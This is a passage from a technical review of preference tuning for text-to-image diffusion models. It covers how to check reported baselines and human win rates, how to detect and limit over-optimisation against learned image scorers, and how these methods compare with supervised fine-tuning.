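Each overall score matches the mean of its six categories, so the difference is not an arithmetic error. The second set of scores is higher in every category, which suggests a different model version, image resolution or sampler setting. Neither table lists the version or resolution, so the cause remains unknown. Luo and colleagues also copied their baseline from earlier publications, and it may not match the model they started from.

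Copied results can also contain mistakes. In the same table, the scores for LlamaGen, another generator, are shifted by one column, so its overall score appears as 0.04 instead of 0.32. PixArt-alpha has an overall score of 0.32, although its six category scores average 0.48. Comparing the overall score with the category average takes a minute and catches errors like these. A reliable baseline requires generating new images from the exact starting model, with the same code and settings as for the tuned one.

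### What a human win rate can support

In ToPO's blind study, 16 people compared Stable Diffusion XL images, using 300 prompts and the same seed for each model. Against Diffusion-DPO, ToPO won 63.3% of comparisons on overall preference, 65.3% on match to the prompt and 70.7% on visual appeal. For $n$ independent comparisons and a win rate $p$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

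With 300 comparisons, 63.3% has a margin of 5.5 points, which gives a range from 57.9% to 68.8%.

The number of comparisons is uncertain, however. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full protocol, but that appendix describes only the automatic tests. All six published win rates, three against Diffusion-DPO and three against the untuned model, correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 150 (63.3%, for example, is 95 wins). They would also fit 300 comparisons per opponent, but only if all six win counts were even, which has about a 1 in 64 chance of happening by coincidence. If each opponent had 150 comparisons, the margin of error would be 7.7 points.

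**Repeated raters.** The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but one person's answers tend to go together. Someone who likes saturated colour may choose the more saturated model again and again. If each rater makes $m$ judgements and the correlation between two judgements by the same rater is $\rho$, the effective number of comparisons is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

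The study doesn't report $\rho$, so the table shows the margin around 63.3% for a few plausible values, assuming the 16 people shared the work equally.

| Comparisons | Independent answers | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.5 points | ±7.5 points | ±9.1 points |
| 150 | ±7.7 points | ±9.2 points | ±10.5 points |

Even with the widest margin of error, the lower end of the range is just above 50%, so the study supports a preference for ToPO. That preference could be slight or as high as about 74%.

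A similar problem arises when several people judge the same two images. If all 16 people had judged the images for all 300 prompts, the formula would give a margin of only 1.4 points for the 4,800 votes. But those votes would still cover just 300 pairs of images, each from a single seed.

A win rate can treat ties in three ways, and the choice can change the result a lot. In Shao and colleagues' published counts for match to the prompt, MaskSense won 92 comparisons against untuned Meissonic, lost 24 and tied 284. Its win rate is 23% of all comparisons, 79% if ties are left out, and 58.5% if each tie counts as half a win. ToPO's published win rate is 63.3%. If 10% of its comparisons were ties and the total includes them, the rate without ties would be about 70%. When ties are common and included in the total, a model can be clearly preferred with a win rate far below 50%, so wins should be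 compared with losses.

A reported win rate should therefore come with:

- the judge, whether people or a named reward model, and the exact question;
- the counts of wins, ties and losses;
- the numbers of raters, prompts and images, and how many people judged each pair;
- the settings for every model, and confirmation that the raters could not identify the models;
- a confidence interval that allows for repeated raters and prompts, and a measure of how far raters agreed.

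A bootstrap can provide a 95% confidence interval for the win rate. The researcher draws raters and prompts at random from the study, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the win rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated win rates is the interval.

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Fleiss's kappa, $(P-P_e)/(1-P_e)$, where $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *DefaultShift* (2026) collected three independent judgements on each of 300 images and reported a kappa of 0.71 for colours and 0.64 for backgrounds. Preferences are less consistent, as the 65.3% agreement between two of ImageReward's annotators corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.31 if chance agreement is 50%.

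Extra votes from the same few raters soon add little precision. With 16 raters and $\rho = 0.05$, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed 16/0.05, or 320, so the margin around a 50% win rate stays above about 5.5 points unless more raters are added, no matter how many images each one judges.

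## Detect and limit over-optimisation of the score

An automatic score is a useful training target only while it agrees with people. Over-optimisation starts when the score keeps rising but people find the pictures no better, or worse. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter definition. They call a score hackable if a model $\pi$ that maximises it can earn less of the true reward $R$ than the reference model it started from:

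$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R]$$

A model that improved for 300 updates and then lost half its gain would not meet this definition, because it is still better than its starting point. A developer would want to catch that case too, by finding the point where human ratings stop improving. That can happen long before the images become worse than the starting model's.

### Why the score and human judgement part ways

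Scorers miss some flaws in images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing scorers on 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had marked one image as containing artefacts and the other as free of them. A scorer was correct if it gave the artefact-free image the higher score, and a tie counted as half a correct answer.

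| Scorer | Chose the clean picture | Tie | Chose the faulty picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| GDino, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM, a vision-language judge of prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
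| MANIQA, an image-quality scorer | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Guessing would score 50%, give or take about 7 points. HPS and DeQA were therefore no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA tended to score the faulty picture higher. Training on any of these four would not reward a generator for fixing a deformed hand.

A learned scorer is also reliable only for pictures like those it was trained on. Tuning moves the generator towards pictures with unusually high scores, and some of those scores are wrong. A KL penalty only partly limits the damage. With $\beta = 0.04$, if the worse of two pictures wrongly scores 0.1 higher, it becomes about 12 times as common as the better one, assuming the reference model produces both equally often. Rule-based rewards, such as text recognition, fail differently because they don't measure anything outside the rule.

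GRPO's group normalisation adds to the problem by turning tiny score differences into full-sized updates, as the CLIP example for shaped advantages showed. He et al. measured the effect by removing the division by the standard deviation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's rules and used HPSv3 as a held-out metric. HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 with the division and to 6.91 without it. In a run on text accuracy, it fell to 8.11 with the division and 8.32 without it. Normalisation therefore accounted for only about 6% of the drop in the GenEval run and 13% in the text run.

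The loss of variety can happen even if the scorer is right. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide the pictures for a prompt into kinds, such as frontal portraits and profiles. If $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$, $\bar r_k$ its average reward and $\bar r$ the average over all pictures, then during training

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

Suppose the model starts with equal numbers of frontal portraits and profiles, which score 0.8 and 0.7 on average. The odds of a frontal portrait grow as $e^{0.1t}$, reaching 10 to 1 at $t = 23$ and 100 to 1 at $t = 46$. The profiles eventually disappear, although they score only 0.1 lower. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ would limit the odds to about 12 to 1. A scorer that rates one picture at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

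### Signs in the pictures and in the training log

The damage depends on the reward. The table combines observations from Ba and colleagues' 2026 work on multi-reward alignment and from the DiverseGRPO, GARDO and Hong studies.

| Training reward | Typical damage |
|---|---|
| HPS | Oversaturated colour, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| CLIP similarity | Pixelated texture, lost detail |
| PickScore | Nearly identical faces, poses and camera angles |
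| Object detector or judge of prompt match | Simple scenes built around one object |
| Text accuracy | Noise and blurred backgrounds |

Ba and colleagues found that a given scorer caused much the same damage under different training methods, so the type of damage can help a developer identify the scorer responsible. Other signs are less specific, such as the over-sharpening and unnatural lighting listed in *NormGuard* (2026). *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows pictures from step 780 of one run that contain people not requested in the prompt and drift towards animation. In He and colleagues' test on FLUX.1-dev, plain GRPO with HPS v2 as the reward added unnecessary detail to the images.

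In the training log, the clearest sign is a training reward that rises while held-out metrics stall or fall. Ba and colleagues question whether such statistics are enough. In one of their runs, human experts saw damage caused by HPS from step 200 onwards. These are the average scores of 50 pictures for one prompt, where ICT and HP are two scorers from the group's own earlier work:

| Step | HPS | CLIP | ICT | HP |
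|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.784 | 0.779 |
| 200 | 0.253 | 0.267 | 0.833 | 0.780 |
| 300 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.873 | 0.780 |
| 400 | 0.230 | 0.192 | 0.858 | 0.780 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.866 | 0.780 |

They conclude that the problem can't be seen in the averages or their spread. That is fair for step 200, but by step 300 CLIP had fallen by almost a quarter while ICT had risen, which should have prompted a closer look. Their comparison between prompts is more persuasive. At step 300, the average CLIP scores for three prompts were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.30, a wider range than the whole decline in the table. If a log scores different prompts at each check, changes in the score may therefore come from the prompts rather than the training. Using the same prompts every time avoids this.

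### What single rewards and combinations produced

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, GDino, ORM, and HPS combined with GDino. Janus-Pro generates image tokens one after another, as a language model generates text, so it is neither a diffusion model nor a masked-token generator. The results show how the rewards behave, but the size of the effects may differ in those two kinds of generator.

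Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. With GDino or ORM, the training reward rose steadily while HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. With HPS, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the measures of composition and prompt match fell. Its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward.

Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains. But the pictures were still oversaturated, and training on each of the four rewards produced distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

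The group then built a reward for this fault, called ArtifactReward, from about 200 generated pictures labelled as clean or faulty. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its weights. Only the question put to the model changes. An automatic procedure starts with a simple question about unrealistic artefacts, collects the pictures that the model misjudges, has a language model rewrite the question in response, and keeps the versions that best fit the labels. An example of the final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate style. The reward is

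$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the model's probabilities for answering that the picture does or does not contain artefacts. ArtifactReward chose the clean picture in 161 of the 202 test pairs, with two ties, for an accuracy of 80%. This figure would be too high if the test pairs shared pictures with the set that shaped the question.

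GPT-4o judged the tuned models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
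| ORM | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.485 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| HPS, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

On the small model, every reward raised both scores, even though the pictures had visible faults. On the larger model, which started from a higher level, HPS alone lowered both scores. DanceGRPO with HPS v2.1 alone showed a similar difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX.1-dev. A reward that helped an old or small model may therefore harm a better one.

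Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run on both model sizes. On the small model, the overall gain ranged from 0.012 to 0.053. Adding ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic score whenever HPS was also a reward, as expected if that score partly reflects strong colour. The study used only model judges, so it is unclear how much people would notice the difference.

### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

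Applying a KL penalty to every picture also discourages good pictures that differ from the reference model's output. GARDO applies the penalty only to pictures whose training reward is suspiciously high.

GARDO computes a suspicion score for each picture by taking the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward and subtracting the average share it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two has a suspicion score of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The KL penalty initially applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores, and this share adapts during training. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one after 100 updates, or sooner if the KL distance exceeds a threshold.

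To keep the pictures varied, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using features from the image model DINOv3. A picture with an advantage of 1.0 and a distance of 0.1 ends up with 0.10, while a more unusual one with an advantage of 0.8 and a distance of 0.3 ends up with 0.24. Negative advantages stay the same, so being different doesn't help a bad picture. Because the distances are usually below 1, the formula generally shrinks positive advantages, especially those of near-duplicates, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the diverse pictures.

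The table shows the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval's rules. HPSv3, PickScore and diversity come from DrawBench prompts.

| Version | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, penalty on all pictures, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
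| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same training reward as the unpenalised run and avoided most of that run's loss in quality. It still scored slightly below the untuned model on HPSv3 and PickScore, so it reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. The diversity figure is less convincing because it uses the same DINOv3 features as the training bonus.

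The penalty on all pictures improved held-out scores but lowered the GenEval score by 0.14. One test suggests that a lighter constraint can also help a model learn something new. A model trained with GARDO to draw one to nine objects drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for unpenalised GRPO, 9% with a strong penalty on all pictures and 1% for the untuned model.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

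Ba and colleagues blame over-optimisation on two features of ordinary training. First, many methods minimise a loss of the form $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, where $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a constant target. Because $C$ has no gradient, this loss pushes the score of every picture upwards without end. Second, $C$ is the same for every prompt, although the best achievable score may be lower for a plain white mug than for a dragon over a city. Once the picture of the mug is as good as it can be, only shortcuts raise its score further.

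The other cause is scorers that predict human choices poorly. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. The group created ICT, HP and one of the test sets, so its scorers may have had an advantage.

Their remedy, PG-OT, gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and all four scorers rate them. PG-OT keeps the pictures that no other picture beats on every score, a set called the Pareto frontier. If three pictures have scores of (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), the first two form the frontier, because the third scores lower than each of them on both measures. During training, PG-OT uses optimal transport to match new pictures that fall short of the frontier to points on it with the smallest total distance. It then backpropagates that distance through the last two denoising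 steps.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares new pictures with descriptions of the damage each scorer tends to cause. If it detects damage, training drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the run that Ba and colleagues describe, training dropped HPS at step 200 and resumed from step 100, then dropped CLIP at step 600 and resumed from step 500. By step 800, training with ICT and HP was stable, so the target changed from the stored frontier to the best pictures in each new batch.

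GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 87.5%. The checks made up 0.4% of the training cost. Building the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time.

Ba and colleagues count the share of pictures that beat the untuned model's picture on several scorers at once. Unlike an average, this share can't hide a collapse on one scorer behind a large gain on another. For ICT and HP together, it was 48.0% with PG-OT and 36.2% with the best alternative, which trained on HP alone. If the two scorers were unrelated, a model exactly as good as the untuned one would score about 25%. However, both scorers were also training rewards, and PG-OT's picture won on CLIP only 43.6% of the time.

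The human comparison therefore matters more. Ten annotators preferred PG-OT to the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of comparisons and to the HP-only model in 61.3%. The study used 300 prompts, but all seven published win rates match whole numbers of wins out of 93. If each rate came from 93 independent comparisons, the 61.3% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so PG-OT's lead over training on one good scorer could be small.

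### Whether the KL penalty prevents the damage or delays it

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the KL penalty mainly changes the pace of training. Runs with and without it showed similar damage once they reached comparable rewards. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* calls regularisation essential, but it also claims that the penalty and tighter clipping delay the onset of damage.

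A fair test therefore compares methods at equal reward, not after equal numbers of steps. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) does this by training every method until its aesthetic score is close to 6.0 and then comparing the other metrics. Flow-GRPO's two GenEval runs also ended at the same reward, but only the run with the penalty kept its visual quality, so the penalty did more than slow training down. When PickScore was the reward, the penalty made little difference to quality.

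GARDO's tests with DiffusionNFT gave similar results. Without a penalty, the model reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps, but its HPSv3 score fell to 5.66. With a penalty on all pictures, it reached only 0.72 on GenEval in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 11.51. After 1,200 steps, GenEval had risen to 0.90 and HPSv3 had fallen to 10.04. This fall fits the idea that the penalty delays over-optimisation, but the penalised model still had a much higher HPSv3 score at a similar GenEval score. The penalty was less effective at preserving diversity, which fell from 21.84 to 13.70 with it and to 11.78 without it.

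The disagreement may arise because the penalty matters most when the reward is rule-based. An object detector doesn't measure how attractive a picture is, so only the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the picture attractive. A preference scorer already rewards appearance, so the penalty matters less.

DiverseGRPO left the penalty out of its baseline because it slowed the gain in quality too much for a fair comparison, and Mask-GRPO scored lower on GenEval with the penalty. A developer with a rule-based reward should start with a penalty and allow for perhaps three times as many steps. With a preference scorer, it makes sense to do short runs with and without the penalty and compare them at the same reward.

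### Keeping the pictures varied

The standard penalty is weakest in the early steps, which have the largest effect on diversity. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. With Flow-GRPO's formula and a noise level of 0.7, the penalty for the same change in the network's prediction is 81 times as large near the end of sampling ($t = 0.1$) as near the start ($t = 0.9$). DiverseGRPO therefore penalises only the first four steps, using the squared distance between the two models' average next images without dividing by the noise.

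It also adds a bonus for rare kinds of picture. An image-similarity model, DreamSim, measures how different the pictures in a group look, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into kinds. A picture whose kind has $n_k$ members in a group of $N$ receives

$$E = \sqrt{N/n_k}$$

In a group of 24 images, 20 frontal portraits and four profiles, each frontal portrait gets a bonus of 1.10 and each profile gets 2.45. Training adds 0.7 times this bonus to the quality score. The right value for this weight depends on the scale of the reward, and an additive bonus can also raise the advantage of a poor but unusual image. GARDO multiplies positive advantages instead, partly to avoid these problems.

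With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO scored 0.152 on diversity, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO without a penalty. PickScore was almost the same, at 0.884 and 0.881. The published comparison omits the untuned model, so it shows that DiverseGRPO loses less diversity than Flow-GRPO but not how much it loses.

Yan and colleagues do the opposite in PAST, where the KL penalty grows towards the end of sampling. No direct test has compared the two schedules. If variety is the goal, DiverseGRPO's schedule has better support, since DiverseGRPO measured where variety is lost. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* also describes DivGenBench, a benchmark for measuring this loss.

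### Other safeguards and their price

Adding rewards may cover a single scorer's blind spots, but the reward that is easiest to raise can dominate training. In the weighted sums Ba and colleagues tested, HPS scored the tuned model's image higher in 80% to 86% of comparisons, while the other three scorers did so in 44% to 57%. HPS's rate was 80% even when it had only a tenth of the total weight. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding two preference scorers to a text-accuracy reward slowed the gain in text accuracy. Extra scorers may be more useful for monitoring, as in GARDO, than as rewards.

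A lower learning rate or a narrower clip range makes each update smaller and safer, but reaching the same reward then takes more steps and so more images. GRPO-Guard keeps the probability ratios on a common scale and reweights the gradients, while Pref-GRPO scores pairs of images instead of single ones. Neither method enables the scorer to detect faults it currently misses.

**Early stopping** requires only checks during training and discarding some of that training. It limits the damage from over-optimisation but does not remove the cause, so it cannot raise the quality the reward can reach. In Flow-GRPO's tests, it could not replace the KL penalty.

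**A refreshed reward model.** The most direct way to handle pictures unlike those the scorer learned from is to collect human choices on the tuned model's own output and retrain the scorer on them. This requires new labels for every round. None of GARDO, DiverseGRPO, PG-OT and ArtifactReward tests it, though PG-OT comes closest by dropping a failing scorer. RewardDance uses a larger reward model instead, but He and colleagues object that a larger scorer can still misjudge unfamiliar pictures.

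### A stopping rule

The following rule uses cheap checks during training and people at the end. The thresholds are suggested starting values, not published ones.

1. Before training, choose 200 prompts that are not in the training set and fix four seeds for each. Choose a held-out preference scorer, a factual check such as GenEval, and a diversity score.
2. Score the untuned model several times with different seeds. Twice the standard deviation of each measure is its noise band. Set a floor for diversity, such as 85% of the untuned model's value.
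3. Save and score the model every 100 updates. The preference scorer or factual check triggers a warning when it falls below its best value so far by more than its noise band. Diversity triggers one when it falls below the floor.
4. Stop when the same measure triggers a warning at two checks in a row, or when two measures do so at the same check. Return to the last checkpoint without a warning.
5. Have people compare that checkpoint with the untuned model on new prompts. Do this even if the run ends without a warning.

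The rule does not use the training reward because that reward rises in both good and bad runs. People make the final decision because several scorers can be wrong at the same time, as in the SRPO comparison.

Here is an invented log for a run with HPS v2 as the training reward. The noise bands are 0.03 for ImageReward and 0.02 for GenEval, and the diversity floor is 0.187.

| Update | HPS v2 (training reward) | ImageReward | GenEval | Diversity | Warnings |
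|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.220 | None |
| 100 | 0.301 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.214 | None |
| 200 | 0.312 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.207 | None |
| 300 | 0.322 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.199 | None |
| 400 | 0.331 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.188 | GenEval |
| 500 | 0.339 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.171 | All three |

At update 400, GenEval is 0.03 below its best value, a drop larger than the noise band. A single warning could be due to chance, so training continues. At update 500, GenEval gives a second warning in a row, and so do the other two measures for the first time. The developer stops training and returns to the checkpoint from update 300, which keeps about two-thirds of the rise in the training reward.

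Suppose people then compare the model from update 300 with the untuned model on 100 new prompts. They prefer the tuned model 62 times and the untuned one 28 times, with 10 ties. Excluding ties, the tuned model wins 69% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 78% if the answers are independent, so the developer can keep it. If the split had been 40 to 45, the developer would next test the model from update 200. If people did not prefer that model either, the developer should change the reward, because more training on the same reward is unlikely to help.

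## Compare the gains with supervised fine-tuning

Because supervised fine-tuning alone can beat the base model, a preference method has to be judged against a supervised model as well.

Early results favoured preference tuning. DPOK (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards higher ImageReward scores, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on the base model's own pictures, weighted by their scores. Reinforcement learning generally gave better prompt match and image quality. But the supervised run learned only from the base model's pictures, while reinforcement learning kept generating new ones as the model improved. In the ImageReward study of the same year, a supervised model trained on filtered pictures came within four points of ReFL when people compared each with the untuned model.

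More recent studies use other methods and different training pictures. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested Diffusion-DRO, which trains a model to favour selected pictures over its own output. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested TDPO, which keeps the picture fixed and trains the model to favour the correct prompt over an altered one. The table lists their results alongside those from the DPOK, Diff.-NPO and ToPO studies.

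| Study | Base model | Pictures for supervised training | Judge | How the supervised model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The base model's own, weighted by score | Reward models and people | Behind reinforcement learning |
| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stored Pick-a-Pic winners | Five automatic scorers | Ahead of stored-pair DPO on four, behind Diff.-NPO on all five |
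| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | The best of the model's own fresh pictures | The same five scorers | Far behind DPO on average |
| Wu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 500 pictures with top HPS v2 scores | Four other scorers | Behind Diffusion-DRO on all four |
| Xian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A million captioned pictures | Four automatic scorers | Ahead of DPO on two, behind on two |
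| Xu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stored winners | Five automatic scorers | Ahead of DPO and behind ToPO on all five |
| Xu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Stored winners | Five automatic scorers | Behind DPO on all five |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these results mostly agree with *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, which argues that Diffusion-DPO and its successors end up as weak methods similar to supervised fine-tuning.

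### The apparent conflict on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In the ToPO study, training on the winners does better than Diffusion-DPO on this model. Hu and colleagues write that supervised training on stored winners does worse than preference methods, but their own numbers do not support this for DPO on stored pairs. The table gives win rates against the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, as judged by each automatic scorer.

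| Study | Training data | Method | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stored Pick-a-Pic pairs | Supervised | 73.4% | 80.7% | 74.9% | 56.3% |
| | | DPO | 73.3% | 69.8% | 61.7% | 57.1% |
| Xian and colleagues | Stored Pick-a-Pic pairs | Supervised | 70.2% | 84.2% | 76.4% | 61.2% |
| | | DPO | 71.6% | 70.2% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| Xian and colleagues | A million captioned pictures | Supervised | 71.2% | 62.0% | 72.8% | 50.8% |
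| | | Supervised, then DPO | 72.8% | 52.4% | 68.6% | 54.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | The model's own fresh pictures | Supervised | 40.4% | 46.6% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| | | DPO | 77.4% | 82.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |

With stored Pick-a-Pic pairs, the two methods tie on PickScore. Chance alone can move a rate by about four points in a test of 500 prompts. Supervised training leads by 11 to 14 points on HPS v2 and by about 13 on ImageReward, differences that a paper reporting only PickScore would miss. Hu and colleagues' statement holds for the methods that train on fresh pictures, which beat the stored winners on all five scorers.

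The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these tables may rest on the same few training runs. Xian and colleagues copied their stored-pair figures from the paper on DSPO, another preference method, and Xu and colleagues scored checkpoints that other researchers had released. Hu and colleagues give no source for their stored-pair models.

### Why the result reverses on Stable Diffusion XL

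Xu and colleagues' scores show the reversal. ToPO started from the supervised checkpoint for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from the base model for Stable Diffusion XL.

| Model | PickScore, 1.5 | ImageReward, 1.5 | GenEval, 1.5 | PickScore, XL | ImageReward, XL | GenEval, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.54 | 0.074 | 0.438 | 21.87 | 0.744 | 0.578 |
| Supervised on winners | 21.18 | 0.642 | 0.488 | 21.48 | 0.647 | 0.546 |
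| Diffusion-DPO | 20.95 | 0.250 | 0.459 | 22.26 | 0.934 | 0.592 |
| ToPO | 21.54 | 0.812 | 0.509 | 22.27 | 1.032 | 0.617 |

The supervised fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL scored below the untuned model on four of the five preference measures and on GenEval. This matches the earlier Diffusion-RPO result.

The most likely cause is still that Pick-a-Pic's winners are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own output but often no better than Stable Diffusion XL's. Hu and colleagues come close to testing this with a fixed base model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the supervised model's win rate, averaged over five scorers, was 71.4% with stored winners and 50.9% with fresh ones, which the model had generated in only ten denoising steps. The runs also differed in that people chose the winners in one and automatic scorers chose them in the other. But Hu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly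 to picture quality, and the table contains no evidence for a better explanation.

DPO, by contrast, rose from 65.1% with stored pairs to 74.8% with fresh ones. On Stable Diffusion XL with fresh pictures, DPO averaged 74.2%, compared with 43.1% for supervised training. Preference tuning can therefore be 6 points worse than supervised training or 31 points better, depending on the pictures and the model.

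Supervised fine-tuning depends on how good the winning image is, while DPO depends on how the winner differs from the loser. Suppose image quality runs from 0 to 10 and the model's average is 5. If the winner is a 7 and the loser a 6, copying the winner improves the model a good deal, while the difference between the two gives DPO only a weak signal. If the winner is a 4 and the loser a 2, copying the winner makes the model worse, but the difference still points towards better images.

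This also explains why, in Startsev and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on ordinary public images lowered its score despite a careful search for training settings. A developer with a current model needs to try training on images better than the model's usual output before concluding that supervised fine-tuning does not work.

### What preference training adds after supervised training

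Many preference-tuning runs start from a supervised checkpoint, so their gain over the base model includes the supervised gain. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO's PickScore is 1.00 higher than the untuned model's, but 0.64 of that gain came from the supervised stage. That stage also accounts for 77% of the gain on ImageReward, 82% on HPS v2 and 70% on GenEval. Stable Diffusion XL had no supervised stage, so its whole PickScore gain of 0.40 comes from ToPO.

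The benefit of plain DPO after supervised training is less clear. Xu and colleagues report starting their retrained Diffusion-DPO from the supervised Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward fell from 0.642 to 0.250, so DPO seems to have undone most of the supervised gain.

The retrained model's scores cast doubt on that reading. They are almost identical to those of the released Diffusion-DPO model, with a PickScore of 20.93 against 20.95 and an ImageReward score of 0.250 for both. This would be a strange coincidence if the retrained model had started from a much better checkpoint and then gotten worse.

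Xu and colleagues also ran ToPO with even weights, which amounts to Diffusion-DPO plus the small term based on the average of the two pictures. That version scored 0.769 on ImageReward, more than 0.5 above the retrained Diffusion-DPO. The added term is unlikely to explain the gap, because removing it from the full method lowered the score by only 0.005. The retrained Diffusion-DPO may have started from the base model after all, or differed in some other setting.

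The even-weight run is probably the better guide. Compared with its supervised starting point, it gained 0.06 on PickScore, which is about one standard deviation across training runs, and 0.13 on ImageReward, but lost 0.017 on GenEval. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that DPO on stored pairs adds little to a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

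Wu and colleagues give a second estimate. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their 500 selected pictures, then continued training from that checkpoint with three preference methods. The table shows how often Diffusion-DRO beat each model, so a lower number means the other model is stronger.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 48.4% | 88.6% |
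| Supervised only | 71.2% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 64.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 70.2% | 58.6% | 64.0% | 58.6% |
| Supervised, then SPO | 86.6% | 81.6% | 42.4% | 87.2% |

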